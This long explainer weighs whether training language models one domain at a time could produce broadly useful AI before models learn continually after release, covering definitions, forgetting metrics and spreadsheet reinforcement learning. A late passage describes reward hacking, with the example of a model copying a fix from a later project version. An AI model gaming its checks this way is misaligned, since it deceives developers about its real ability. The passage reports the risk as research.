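# Whether narrow automation could produce useful general AI before continual learning

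## What exactly is the question?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before release, developers teach them nearly all of their skills. A growing part of that training covers one field at a time, with separate practice material for programming, spreadsheets, legal work and so on. After release, a model normally stops learning, whereas people do much of their learning on the job. The machine equivalent is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after release. The dispute is over whether training models field by field could produce AI that can do most paid cognitive work, or whether developers must first build models that keep learning.

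A new video editor at a podcast might make a competent first cut and still get a page of complaints from the host. Six months later he has few complaints, because she has learned which tangents he likes to keep and where the audience drops off, mostly without being told explicitly. A language model might well produce a better first cut than hers. But in month six it still starts each session with the same weights it had in week one, and corrections from one session don't affect the next unless someone saves them in a note and gives it back to the model.

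The case follows one from Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI. By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce it. He rated the models of the time five out of ten at tasks like tidying a transcript or picking clips. It bothered him more that he had no way to make them improve, so he kept paying people. His June 2025 essay gave the dispute its present form. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that summer that continual learning may be easier than it seems, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sided with Patel, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

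### What a released model is

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights. Each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. They have no obvious meaning to a human reader. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples. The larger version of V4, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights.

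Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. DeepSeek pretrained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from the public internet and licensed collections. Later training is more targeted, and developers may adjust the weights to favour answers that human raters prefer or have the model work through problems that a program can mark. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described training on automatically marked problems as the major new stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

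Once the model is in use, it works from its weights and from the text in its context window, the input it can take into account at one time. V4's window holds a million tokens, about a dozen novels. A model can adapt a good deal to the text in its window without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Patel noticed this when he drafted essays with a model. Its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote one and told the model so, its next suggestions were good. The improvement was lost when the session ended. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because the model has a vast store of information in its weights and a large one in its window but can't transfer anything from the window to the weights.

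Products that seem to remember their users rely on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and supplies its tools, instructions and notes. A chatbot that recalls someone's job has usually looked it up in a separate database, without any change to the model's weights.

Developers have reasons not to keep training models after release. Training a network on something new tends to damage what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that changed with every piece of user feedback would also be easy to corrupt. Hostile users could make it racist, as Transformer points out, and well-meaning users could erode its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has raised the concern that safety tests done before release may not hold for a model that has changed since.

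A released model is normally frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while it is in use. There are laboratory exceptions. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors posted a preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights changed some of its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that, in the best result, the model's score on mathematics problems it had not seen rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The newspaper found no independent replication. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as an editor's experience does over six months.

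### Two meanings of narrow automation

Narrow automation means adding ability through separate training or engineering for each domain or task. People use the phrase for two rather different things.

Narrow automation could mean a world of specialist systems. AlphaGo played Go and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and neither can do the other's work. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), groups both with earlier landmark systems, going back to the Mark I Perceptron, that were each trained for a particular purpose. Sloan considers language models different from all of these. An economy automated with specialist systems would need thousands of them, with people or more software to pass work between them.

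The phrase can also describe a single general model whose training is narrow. The leading laboratories train models this way. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build training environments. These are simulated workplaces where a model practises using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, and has its work checked. He calls this pre-baking. The customer receives one model with all of these skills.

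Specialists may still exist inside the laboratory as an intermediate stage in building a general model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model described above, describes how the company trained separate experts for mathematics, programming and other fields, then used more than ten of them as teachers for one final model. The merging is necessary because such experts are uneven. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes specialists from a common starting point as far ahead in their own domains and far behind in the others. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model merged through a similar process performed slightly worse than each expert working alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish less about their methods than DeepSeek does, and their methods may differ in the details.

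The distinction matters because a collection of specialists covers only the domains for which somebody built a system. A single model can combine several skills in one task, as the editor does when she reads a transcript, judges a joke and operates the software in the same minute. It may also apply something it learned in one field to another. The argument that AlphaGo-style systems could never add up to a general worker is therefore a weak objection to the laboratories' actual plan.

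### Tasks, jobs and wages

Useful general AI means AI that does most paid cognitive work at a quality and cost that employers accept, regardless of how it was built. This definition doesn't specify how to count the work, and the answer to the question can depend on that choice.

A system meets the undemanding standard of task-level generality if it can do well-specified tasks drawn from most occupations. For the podcast, those tasks would include cleaning up a transcript to match a style guide and finding three clips of under a minute on a stated topic. The system would qualify if it did as well on clearly described tasks in accountancy, law, marketing and most other work.

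It could still fail as an editor. Job-level generality means doing whole jobs over months, including the parts that nobody specified in advance. Suppose that in month three the host changes the format, a guest objects to how a clip made her sound, and viewers start leaving ten minutes earlier for no obvious reason. Somebody has to notice each of these things, work out what to do, and still be acting on it in month five. If the host has to notice them and write each one up as a new task, he is doing a good part of the editor's job himself. Patel had a similar experience. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he hired a person to do it because the person would learn what he liked.

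Some of the disagreement comes from people measuring automation differently. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stalled, data on white-collar tasks is so valuable and so easy to collect that companies should be able to automate those tasks within five years. Patel answered that in a total stall, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and that more data would not change this much without continual learning. But he granted that AI would take over many tasks. Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment, so their claims conflict only if automating every task for which data can be collected amounts to automating the job, and they disagree about whether it does.

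*Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of AI safety researchers, uses a more demanding measure. It defines transformative AI as AI that can autonomously perform tasks accounting for most full-time jobs worldwide, or for over half of total world wages. The wage version includes plumbers and nurses as well as editors, so an AI that did most cognitive work could still fall short if manual and in-person work accounted for enough of the world's pay. It also concerns what AI can do, which may be much more than employers have given it to do. Patel suggests defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. This threshold is very strict about knowledge work but excludes manual jobs such as plumbing.

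### What could come first

The simplest possibility is that narrow automation suffices. Developers keep adding domains, the remaining gaps shrink, and eventually a frozen model with good notes does most paid cognitive work while continual learning is still a research problem. Bricken's remark suggests this possibility. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Patel's essay, is less sceptical than Patel on many points. Mowshowitz has written elsewhere that models stuck near current levels without continual learning would still have a "transformational impact". That may well be right, but a technology can have such an impact without doing most paid cognitive work, as the internet did.

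This route could also stall. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked his guests what technical obstacle would best explain a 2036 without superintelligence. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which AI systems are extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a persistent gap remains between the simulation and real work, and continual learning is still unsolved. He thought this outcome unlikely because such training already generalises to some extent in practice.

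Alternatively, continual learning could arrive early and make most of the domain training unnecessary. Nobody would pay for a simulated Excel workplace if the model could learn Excel in its first week at a firm, as a new employee does. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes it pointless for labs to train in these skills beforehand, or they won't, and AGI is not imminent.

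Both halves of that argument can be questioned. Patel allows that it makes sense to train common skills such as browser use once, centrally, whatever models can learn later. And getting from "models won't soon learn on the job" to "AGI is not imminent" requires assuming that AGI needs learning on the job, which is the point in dispute. Patel supports this assumption with a story about a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel replies that the model would have to be trained for the way this particular lab prepares its slides, and then again for the lab's next small peculiarity, and that human workers are valuable because nobody has to do this for them. How well the story supports the assumption depends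 on how much of this local knowledge a model can pick up from its context window.

The two developments might also merge gradually. In a comment under Patel's first essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sketched how developers could add a further round of training every week, then every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work, until a more elegant method replaced this clumsy one. *When Memories Get Good* predicts a more modest version, in which models simply get better at using stored notes. Patel also expects continual learning to arrive gradually, much as in-context learning has kept improving since GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020. If so, there may be no date on which continual learning arrived. Whether useful general AI came "before" it would then depend on whether notes outside the weights count as continual learning, and on whether usefulness is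 judged by tasks, jobs or wages.

Finally, narrow automation of AI research could itself produce continual learning. This is Kokotajlo's main reason for disagreeing with Patel about dates. He argues that once AI systems outdo the best human programmers, algorithmic progress will speed up and flexible learning on the job will soon follow. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the same essay, likewise expects fully automated AI research before any system matches the best humans in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each example. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He also counts the laboratories' spending on skills like a consultant's use of PowerPoint as evidence against the idea, since an automated AI researcher wouldn't need them.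 That inference is weak, because a company with customers has reason to sell slide-making today whatever it expects from its research next year.

At least one laboratory seems to take the possibility seriously. In its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted by Zvi in *AI #193*, November 2026). Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves, so this is weak evidence about timing. If this did happen, narrow automation would have succeeded before continual learning in one occupation, AI research, but continual learning could still arrive before AI was doing most of the others.

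## What counts as continual learning, and how is it measured?

Suppose the podcast host tells a model, for the fifth time, to leave in his tangents about naval history. If the system is to act on this next week, something in it has to change this week. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools), covers all the possible changes with one rule:

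(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, and s for everything the system keeps outside them, such as notes, saved instructions and reusable procedures. The experience e includes the rejected cut and the host's complaint about it. U is the procedure that turns experience into a change, and n counts the updates. A training run changes θ, and a note-taking program changes s. In a frozen model θ doesn't change, so the system can keep a record of the complaint only in s.

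A system could follow this rule without learning anything useful, for instance by storing every complaint and never reading any of them. Definitions of continual learning therefore add conditions, which differ a good deal.

Most definitions of continual learning require the change to last. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may answer one question better by searching longer or trying several answers, but this usually leaves the system unchanged. The preprint model that rewrote some of its own weights did not learn continually by this standard either, because its changes lasted only for a session.

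### Rival definitions

The oldest definition of continual learning is learning new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. It comes from work on neural networks, where researchers demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989. The model learns tasks one after another, and after task k it should have a low total error over all k tasks, although it can no longer see most of the data for the earlier ones.

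Hou and colleagues find three assumptions behind this classical version: learning happens in a training stage before release, the weights hold what the model has learned, and updates come from repeated small corrections to the weights, using collected data. A laboratory that trains a model on programming, then on spreadsheets, then on law, and takes care to preserve its programming ability, is therefore doing continual learning in the classical sense, even if the model learns nothing from its work after release. Under this definition, narrow automation can't come before continual learning, because a large part of that automation is continual learning.

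Building a separate system for each task is an easy way to pass the classical test. Training AlphaFold, for example, did not affect AlphaGo's skill at Go. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent can look stable because it uses separate models, replays all its past experience, or has stopped learning. Separate models and endless replay replace the original problem with a growing need for storage and computation. Meinert and colleagues also warn of the opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things after many updates.

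Newer definitions of continual learning no longer require learning to change a model's weights. *Continual Learning Exam* defines an agent as learning continually when it uses its interactions and the feedback on them to update its stored state, its weights or both, so that it does later tasks better while keeping useful earlier abilities. Developers were already extending in-context learning before this definition appeared. From 2023 they built agents that saved lessons from earlier attempts and gave them back to the model later.

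*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a series of posts about large language models (LLMs) on the forum LessWrong, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, while people are using it. How effective a learner it is depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful new knowledge and capabilities from the updates, and how well it avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could already do. The updates can be made to the model's weights, the context window, stores of memories, the program around the model, or the agent's tools. Today's coding agents already count as continual learners because they keep files of instructions and insights from one session to the next, but the posts rate them as very weak ones.

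The writers had sent an earlier wording to a handful of AI safety researchers. Everyone who rated it gave it at least five out of ten, but two objected that it seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes skills for itself. Their reading is understandable, because the earlier wording referred to "online" updates and new capabilities, which both suggest training. The final wording drops "online" and includes knowledge as well as capabilities.

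Another reader asked why forgetting should count against a learner, since people's skills go rusty too. The writers replied that people would be better learners if they forgot less. The reader has a point, though, and *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives it a formal basis. It defines the goal as maximizing average reward over an endless future with limited computation. Under this definition, a learner with limited resources doesn't need to remember everything. For example, an editor loses nothing by forgetting the keyboard shortcuts of a program that the show stopped using last spring.

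*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by a team from UC Berkeley and elsewhere, moves the emphasis away from forgetting altogether and defines continual learning as "increasing competence as the world changes". The world can change in space, when the model meets a new domain, or in time, when the task stays the same but the facts change. Different changes over time call for different responses. When company accounts drift from year to year, a good learner keeps whatever pattern holds across the years and ignores the rest. When a company replaces its chief executive, the learner should change one belief and leave the others alone. An agent's own actions also alter its surroundings, so each step starts from the conditions the last one left. This definition fits the editor's job better than "A, then B" does, because her task in month six is the same as in week one, while the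 audience, the format and the backlog of episodes have all changed.

Meinert and colleagues describe the most demanding version, in which the learner gets no labels that tell it which task it is on or when the task changes. It has one continuous lifetime, with no resets to undo its mistakes, and it updates throughout. People may still give it instructions. The editor works under these conditions, since nobody announces that the audience has changed, and publishing a clip that embarrassed a guest can't be undone. They list this as the first of ten desirable properties and say that an agent might learn continually without having all of them. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten. Their conditions also don't specify whether the agent stores what it learns in its weights or in notes.

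Definitions of this kind don't settle who designs the learning. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts agents into five tiers by how much of it they manage themselves:

- At the first tier, fixed rules determine what an agent keeps and when it updates.
- At the second, the agent makes those decisions itself within a given family of tasks.
- At the third, it adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields without a new human-designed procedure for each.
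- At the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a research problem that somebody has given it.
- At the fifth, it chooses the problems too.

Current products such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are at the first tier with some signs of the second.

The step from the second tier to the third matters most to the dispute. If an agent could work out for itself how to learn an unfamiliar trade, developers would have little reason to build a training environment for each one. An agent below the third tier can learn continually and still need narrow automation to enter each new field. An early, weak form of continual learning would therefore not make the domain-by-domain route obsolete, though Patel's argument that pre-baking skills is pointless seems to assume it would.

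### A new model every few months

Laboratories release new models every few months, and the new ones are usually better. Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that models learn continuously in this sense. In the update rule, U is then a training run that happens a few times a year, e is whatever data the laboratory has gathered, and every customer gets the same new θ. Hou and colleagues treat successive versions as a real continual-learning problem, because each round of training can erode what the model learned in earlier rounds. If the data include records of customers' work, the new model has also improved from experience gathered after its predecessor's release.

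But the host would hardly notice this kind of learning. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short personal essay, imagines a laboratory that collects successful sessions from its coding tool and trains them into a new release every month. The essay grants that this might produce a very powerful coding agent, but argues that the model still couldn't automate whole jobs. The training improves only its world model (its general picture of how things work), and not its world state (its grasp of what is happening in a particular job). It may well add to the next release's general knowledge of podcast editing, but it won't add the fact that last month's guest asked for a story about her brother to be cut, or that the host no longer likes cold opens.

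The laboratory could try to train on such details, but six months of one host's corrections would be a tiny fraction of its training data. Many firms would also reasonably refuse to put their private knowledge into a model their competitors rent.

More frequent releases don't solve this. The weekly or daily training rounds that Kokotajlo imagined would shorten the delay, but a single set of weights would still have to serve every customer. Separate weights for each customer would be more personal, but Mowshowitz has pointed out that the customer would have to repeat the training whenever a better general model appeared, or stay one model behind. Notes kept in a text file can be read by any later model. The essay omits this option when it places the world state entirely in the model's temporary memory of the current session. General knowledge from new releases and local knowledge from notes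 might together cover most of what a job requires, though no definition can settle whether they do.

### Scores that show learning, and scores that don't

Suppose a developer trains a model on three podcast tasks in order, and after each stage tests it on all three. The results, invented here, form what researchers call a forgetting matrix:

| | Transcripts | Clips | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40% | 30% | 20% |
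| After training on transcripts | 80% | 35% | 20% |
| After training on clips | 70% | 75% | 30% |
| After training on titles | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Backward transfer measures how later training affects earlier skills, and a negative value means forgetting. For every task but the last, the developer subtracts the score right after training on that task from the final score, then averages the differences. Scores fell from 80 to 60 on transcripts and from 75 to 70 on clips, so backward transfer is the average of −20 and −5, or −12.5 points.

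Forward transfer is how much earlier training helps with later tasks. For every task but the first, the developer subtracts the untrained model's score from the score just before training on that task. By then, the score for clips had risen from 30 to 35 and the score for titles from 20 to 30, so forward transfer averages 7.5 points. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* treats this as the more informative of the two measures. A model can do well on its current task by sacrificing the others, but it can improve on tasks it has yet to train on only if something it learned carries over.

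The same matrix works for notes, with one row for each version of the notes. Updating notes can also erase earlier gains. In the Berkeley team's tests, a method that rewrites the model's instructions gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology.

Backward transfer can be misleading on its own. A frozen model without notes never learns anything it could lose, so it scores exactly zero, which looks better than −12.5. And when facts have changed, keeping an old answer is a mistake. The Berkeley team tests for this by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and listing which facts changed and which stayed the same. A good learner updates its answers on the changed facts and keeps its answers on the others. The team calls failure to do this "catastrophic memorizing".

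Suppose another model scores 90% on every task in every row of the table. It has learned nothing, but its final average is 90%, against 70% for the model above, so anyone who saw only the final scores would pick it as the better learner. A rising score doesn't prove that a model is learning either, since the later tasks may be easier. A good memory isn't enough either. *Continual Learning Exam* criticises existing memory tests because they ask an agent questions about its past but don't check whether its memories improve its later work.

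A reset control deals with most of this. The tester runs the same system through the same tasks again, wiping its memory before each task. Apart from chance, any difference between the two runs comes from what the system kept from earlier tasks.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, build a measure on this comparison. They use ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to work out from a few examples how one grid turns into another. Their main test has 25 kinds of puzzle, which come back after gaps with fresh grids, for 200 rounds in all. A wrong answer costs one point and so does asking for an example. Failing to solve the puzzle costs the full budget of 16. The measure, called the share learned, is:

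share learned = (cost with resets − cost with memory) ÷ (cost with resets − cost with perfect memory)

Perfect memory here means using the usual share of the budget the first time a kind of puzzle appears and none when it returns. Suppose each kind appears five times, and a weak model with resets uses 60% of its budget every time. With perfect memory it would use 60% the first time and nothing the other four times, an average of 12%. With its actual notes it averages 36%, so its share learned is (60 − 36) ÷ (60 − 12), or 0.5. A much stronger model that uses 10% both with resets and with notes has a share learned of zero, even though it is far better at the puzzles.

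A system can have a positive share learned without storing any rule for solving the puzzles. Lenton and colleagues included a simple program that only saves the examples it has paid for and shows them again whenever the puzzle returns. Its share learned was 0.31 with one model and 0.41 with another. They therefore freeze every system at the end and test it separately on fresh grids for familiar puzzles and on puzzles it has never seen. The program cut its costs considerably on the familiar puzzles but not at all on the new ones. After six months, a human editor is better at editing this host's show and probably podcasts in general, but an employer who wants someone for one show mainly needs the improvement on that show.

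Grid puzzles are very different from paid work, but more realistic tests make learning harder to isolate. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and the later ones draw on things the agent could have learned earlier, such as a user's preferences or the quirks of a tool. The best system passed 47.7% of the assignments, but that figure alone doesn't show how much it learned. An agent may fail the fourth assignment because it has forgotten the user's preferences, or because it can't do the accounting. It also has to pass each assignment to reach the next, so an agent that fails the first is counted as failing all five.

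### Two assessments of the gap

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics and vision, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers the ability to keep learning new information. GPT-5 scored above zero on the other nine abilities.

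The sample questions for that ability are everyday requests, such as summarising the ending of a novel draft the system saw yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to the standard the user discussed with it earlier in the week. One subtest measures whether the system applies a person's preferences and corrections consistently over time without a reminder, which is roughly what the host wants.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that developers work around the gap with long context windows and searchable stores of documents. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" that give a brittle illusion of generality, and argue that long windows won't be enough for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as one possible remedy. Their score of zero therefore depends partly on what counts as memory. A chatbot with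 saved notes could probably read back the grocery list in another of their sample questions, but it would earn a point only if the tester accepted the notes.

No later rescoring seems to exist. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reworks the same scores so that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, and it too has zeros for every kind of memory storage. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Under the original scheme, such a system could score 90% if it were perfect at everything else.

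A more important limit for the question of paid work is that the score measures human-like cognitive abilities and does not directly predict automation, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. GPT-5's zero on memory storage is good evidence that it did not learn as people do, but it doesn't measure how much of people's work GPT-5 could do anyway.

A paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists eight indicators of progress on current limitations that AI may have to overcome to reach AGI, and assesses progress on each. Continual learning after deployment is one of the eight, and a few of the others are related to it. The paper identifies learning on the job as a plausible obstacle, but does not show that AI must overcome it to do most paid cognitive work.

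### Before which kind of continual learning?

To judge whether useful general AI could come before continual learning, we need to distinguish only two senses of the term. In the broad sense, continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after release, without losing earlier abilities, whether the improvement is in the model's weights or outside them. The strict sense also requires the improvement to be in the weights.

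Continual learning in the broad sense already exists in a weak form, so the remaining question is whether narrow automation could produce useful general AI before a good version exists. This could easily happen for individual tasks, because a well-specified task includes the information needed to do it, and the system doesn't have to remember last week. It could not happen for whole jobs, even if narrow training produced the rest of the AI's skills, because an AI that works as an editor for months has to keep acting on what it noticed weeks earlier. That is continual learning in the broad sense, wherever the system stores the information.

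If continual learning strictly means updating a model's weights, it is unclear at both levels which would come first. A frozen model with good enough notes might do the editor's job for years while the problem of updating weights safely remained unsolved. Narrow automation would then have produced useful general AI first, but that system would still be learning on the job through its notes, as Patel says a useful worker must.

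## How are models trained one domain at a time, and what does it cost?

Narrow automation happens before release, so it requires no continual learning in either the broad or the strict sense. Instead, developers have to build and pay for training environments and other practice material for each domain. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls this work piecemeal and laborious.

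The central method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked.

### One spreadsheet task, step by step

A bank might ask a junior analyst to build a financial model, a workbook that forecasts a company's accounts and estimates what the company is worth. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tests AI agents on this job. The agents receive three years of audited accounts and must forecast the next five years and calculate an implied share price. The income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement must agree with one another, and every forecast must be a live formula, so that changing one assumption changes the results that depend on it.

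Training a model on such work requires a large supply of tasks. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a complete published example that uses simpler spreadsheet problems and a small open model with four billion weights. The researchers filtered 18,855 threads from a forum where people ask for help with Excel down to 5,928 tasks. Each task has an instruction, at least one starting workbook and a finished workbook that serves as the answer. Writing the answers by hand would have cost too much, so coding agents worked them out from the advice in each thread, and automatic checks removed the faulty ones.

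The model also needs somewhere to practise. Chi and colleagues connected their model to real Microsoft Excel, with tools for tasks such as finding cells and filling in formulas. Every attempt had its own folder, so many could run at once without overwriting each other's files. When a developer can't run the real software this way, as with a shopping website, somebody has to build a copy.

The checker then opens the workbook the model has produced, recalculates it and compares the relevant cells with the answer. The reward is 1 if they all match, allowing for tiny numerical differences, and 0 otherwise.

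The model then attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because its choices are partly random. Chi and colleagues compare them using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

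If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Tasks therefore have to be hard but not impossible. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several interviewees wanted at least 2–3% of attempts to succeed at the start. Once about 70% succeed, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

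Training now adjusts the weights. Steps from the successful attempts become more likely and steps from the failed ones less likely. Over all the tasks, the procedure tries to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how far the model's choices have moved from what they would have been before training, and β sets the penalty for moving. Each attempt gets a single reward, so a needless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Telling the two steps apart takes many attempts, which is a large part of why this kind of training needs so much practice.

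Finally, the developer tests the model on tasks it has not seen. After 60 rounds of updates, Chi and colleagues' model solved 23.4% of the problems in a separate benchmark, up from 12.0% for the original model. Before any training, better instructions for working in spreadsheets raised the score to 15.6%, and better tools raised it to 19.3%. Reinforcement learning added the last 4.1 points. Most of the gain therefore came from building a better harness for one domain, which is also narrow automation. The balance may be different for the laboratories, which train much larger models for much longer.

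### When no automatic check exists

Comparing cells works for a forum question with one right answer, but it misses much of what makes a financial model good. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, asked agents to build 101 workbooks from scratch and marked them against 129 criteria. Fixed rules could check only 20 of these, so another AI model had to judge the other 109, such as whether the row labels are clear.

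One of the tasks required a daily forecast covering ten years and the answers to 130 questions. A single agent running Anthropic's Fable 5.1 answered all 130 correctly and would have received full marks if only the answers had been checked. It failed the task because it had typed in the dates and the ten-year horizon as fixed values, and the workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially.

Experts can fill the gap in two ways, the first of which is to demonstrate the work. A developer can record an expert building the workbook and then train the model to reproduce the steps, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Barber and Denain explain that this requires only one good example of a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality. Demonstrations can also help a model succeed occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to build on.

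Experts can also write a rubric, or marking scheme. *FrontierFinance* (2026) includes one for modelling a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. On one item, a workbook gets 20 points if a reviewer can largely trace its logic, 5 if that is difficult and 0 if it is impossible. A judge model can apply such a rubric to every attempt, and the points become the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did this with GRPO and further reduced the experts' role by having a strong model write the rubrics, guided by reference answers. In an experiment described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), combining rubrics for open-ended problems with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

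However, a judge model makes mistakes. When Poeltl and colleagues compared theirs with human experts on 1,152 verdicts, it was right 96.4% of the time but missed 11.1% of the real faults. That may be good enough for ranking agents, but mistakes matter more in training, because a model that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find faulty behavior that the judge accepts, and training then reinforces it. This is reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently put protection against it first when they described a good environment. It affects automatic checks too. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a programming error may instead look up the fix in a later version of the same project.

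Running the judge can be cheap. It cost about $12 for the whole training run in a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026). Average scores on the training tasks rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Experts' time costs far more. Poeltl and colleagues' benchmark took about 2,095 person-hours to develop, or roughly 21 hours per task.

### Checkable and repeatable

RLVR works well in a domain only if a program or judge can check the results and the model can repeat its attempts cheaply and in parallel. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that the second condition, which he calls grindability, matters as much as the first.

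Coding meets both conditions. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, ask them all to add the same missing feature, and run the tests. Computer use, which means operating websites and applications as a person would, is also easy to check, since the agent either ordered the right item or didn't. But a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why computer use has improved more slowly than coding.

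The contrast is suggestive, but Patel gives no scores for the lag, and he names other causes: models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes about a million tokens of context. Office software offers a partial test, because developers can copy it and run it in parallel. In the results that Chi and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 18.4% of one set of spreadsheet problems using Excel, and Microsoft's Copilot solved 57.7% in 2025. This fits Patel's explanation, although agents that edit spreadsheets through special tools avoid some of the difficulty of working from a screen.

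The October 2026 results from Poeltl and colleagues suggest that, for the best agents, handling the software is no longer the main difficulty in this domain. When Claude and GPT agents got the numbers wrong, 85% of the failures came from misreading the instructions or poor professional judgment, and 13% came from errors in building or delivering the workbook. More copies of Excel would help with the 85% only if the practice tasks also taught careful reading and judgment.

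Patel accepts that models may soon master computer use, because developers are building copies of common applications for them to practise on. He thinks skills such as building a business, winning court cases or getting a candidate elected will be much harder to practise this way. The results may take months or years and depend on people outside the data centre. Nobody can rerun a trial a thousand times with different opening statements to find out which one works.

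One reply is that models can now write the simulators. Patel agrees that this would help a lot with copies of applications. There is good evidence that it works for programming tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026; this is the analyst Dylan Patel, not the podcaster) describes a pipeline that began with 450,000 code changes from public projects. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each project, and the pipeline kept a task only if the known fix made failing tests pass without breaking others. This left 21,336 tasks. Chi and colleagues similarly used coding agents to produce answer workbooks.

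In both examples, though, real software can expose a bad task, and a simulated jury has no comparable check. It would be only as realistic as the model's idea of how jurors think, and training would reward whatever persuaded the simulated jurors. Patel also describes a more ambitious version, which he calls dreaming and considers much more speculative, where a model builds simulations of a particular user's work and practices in them.

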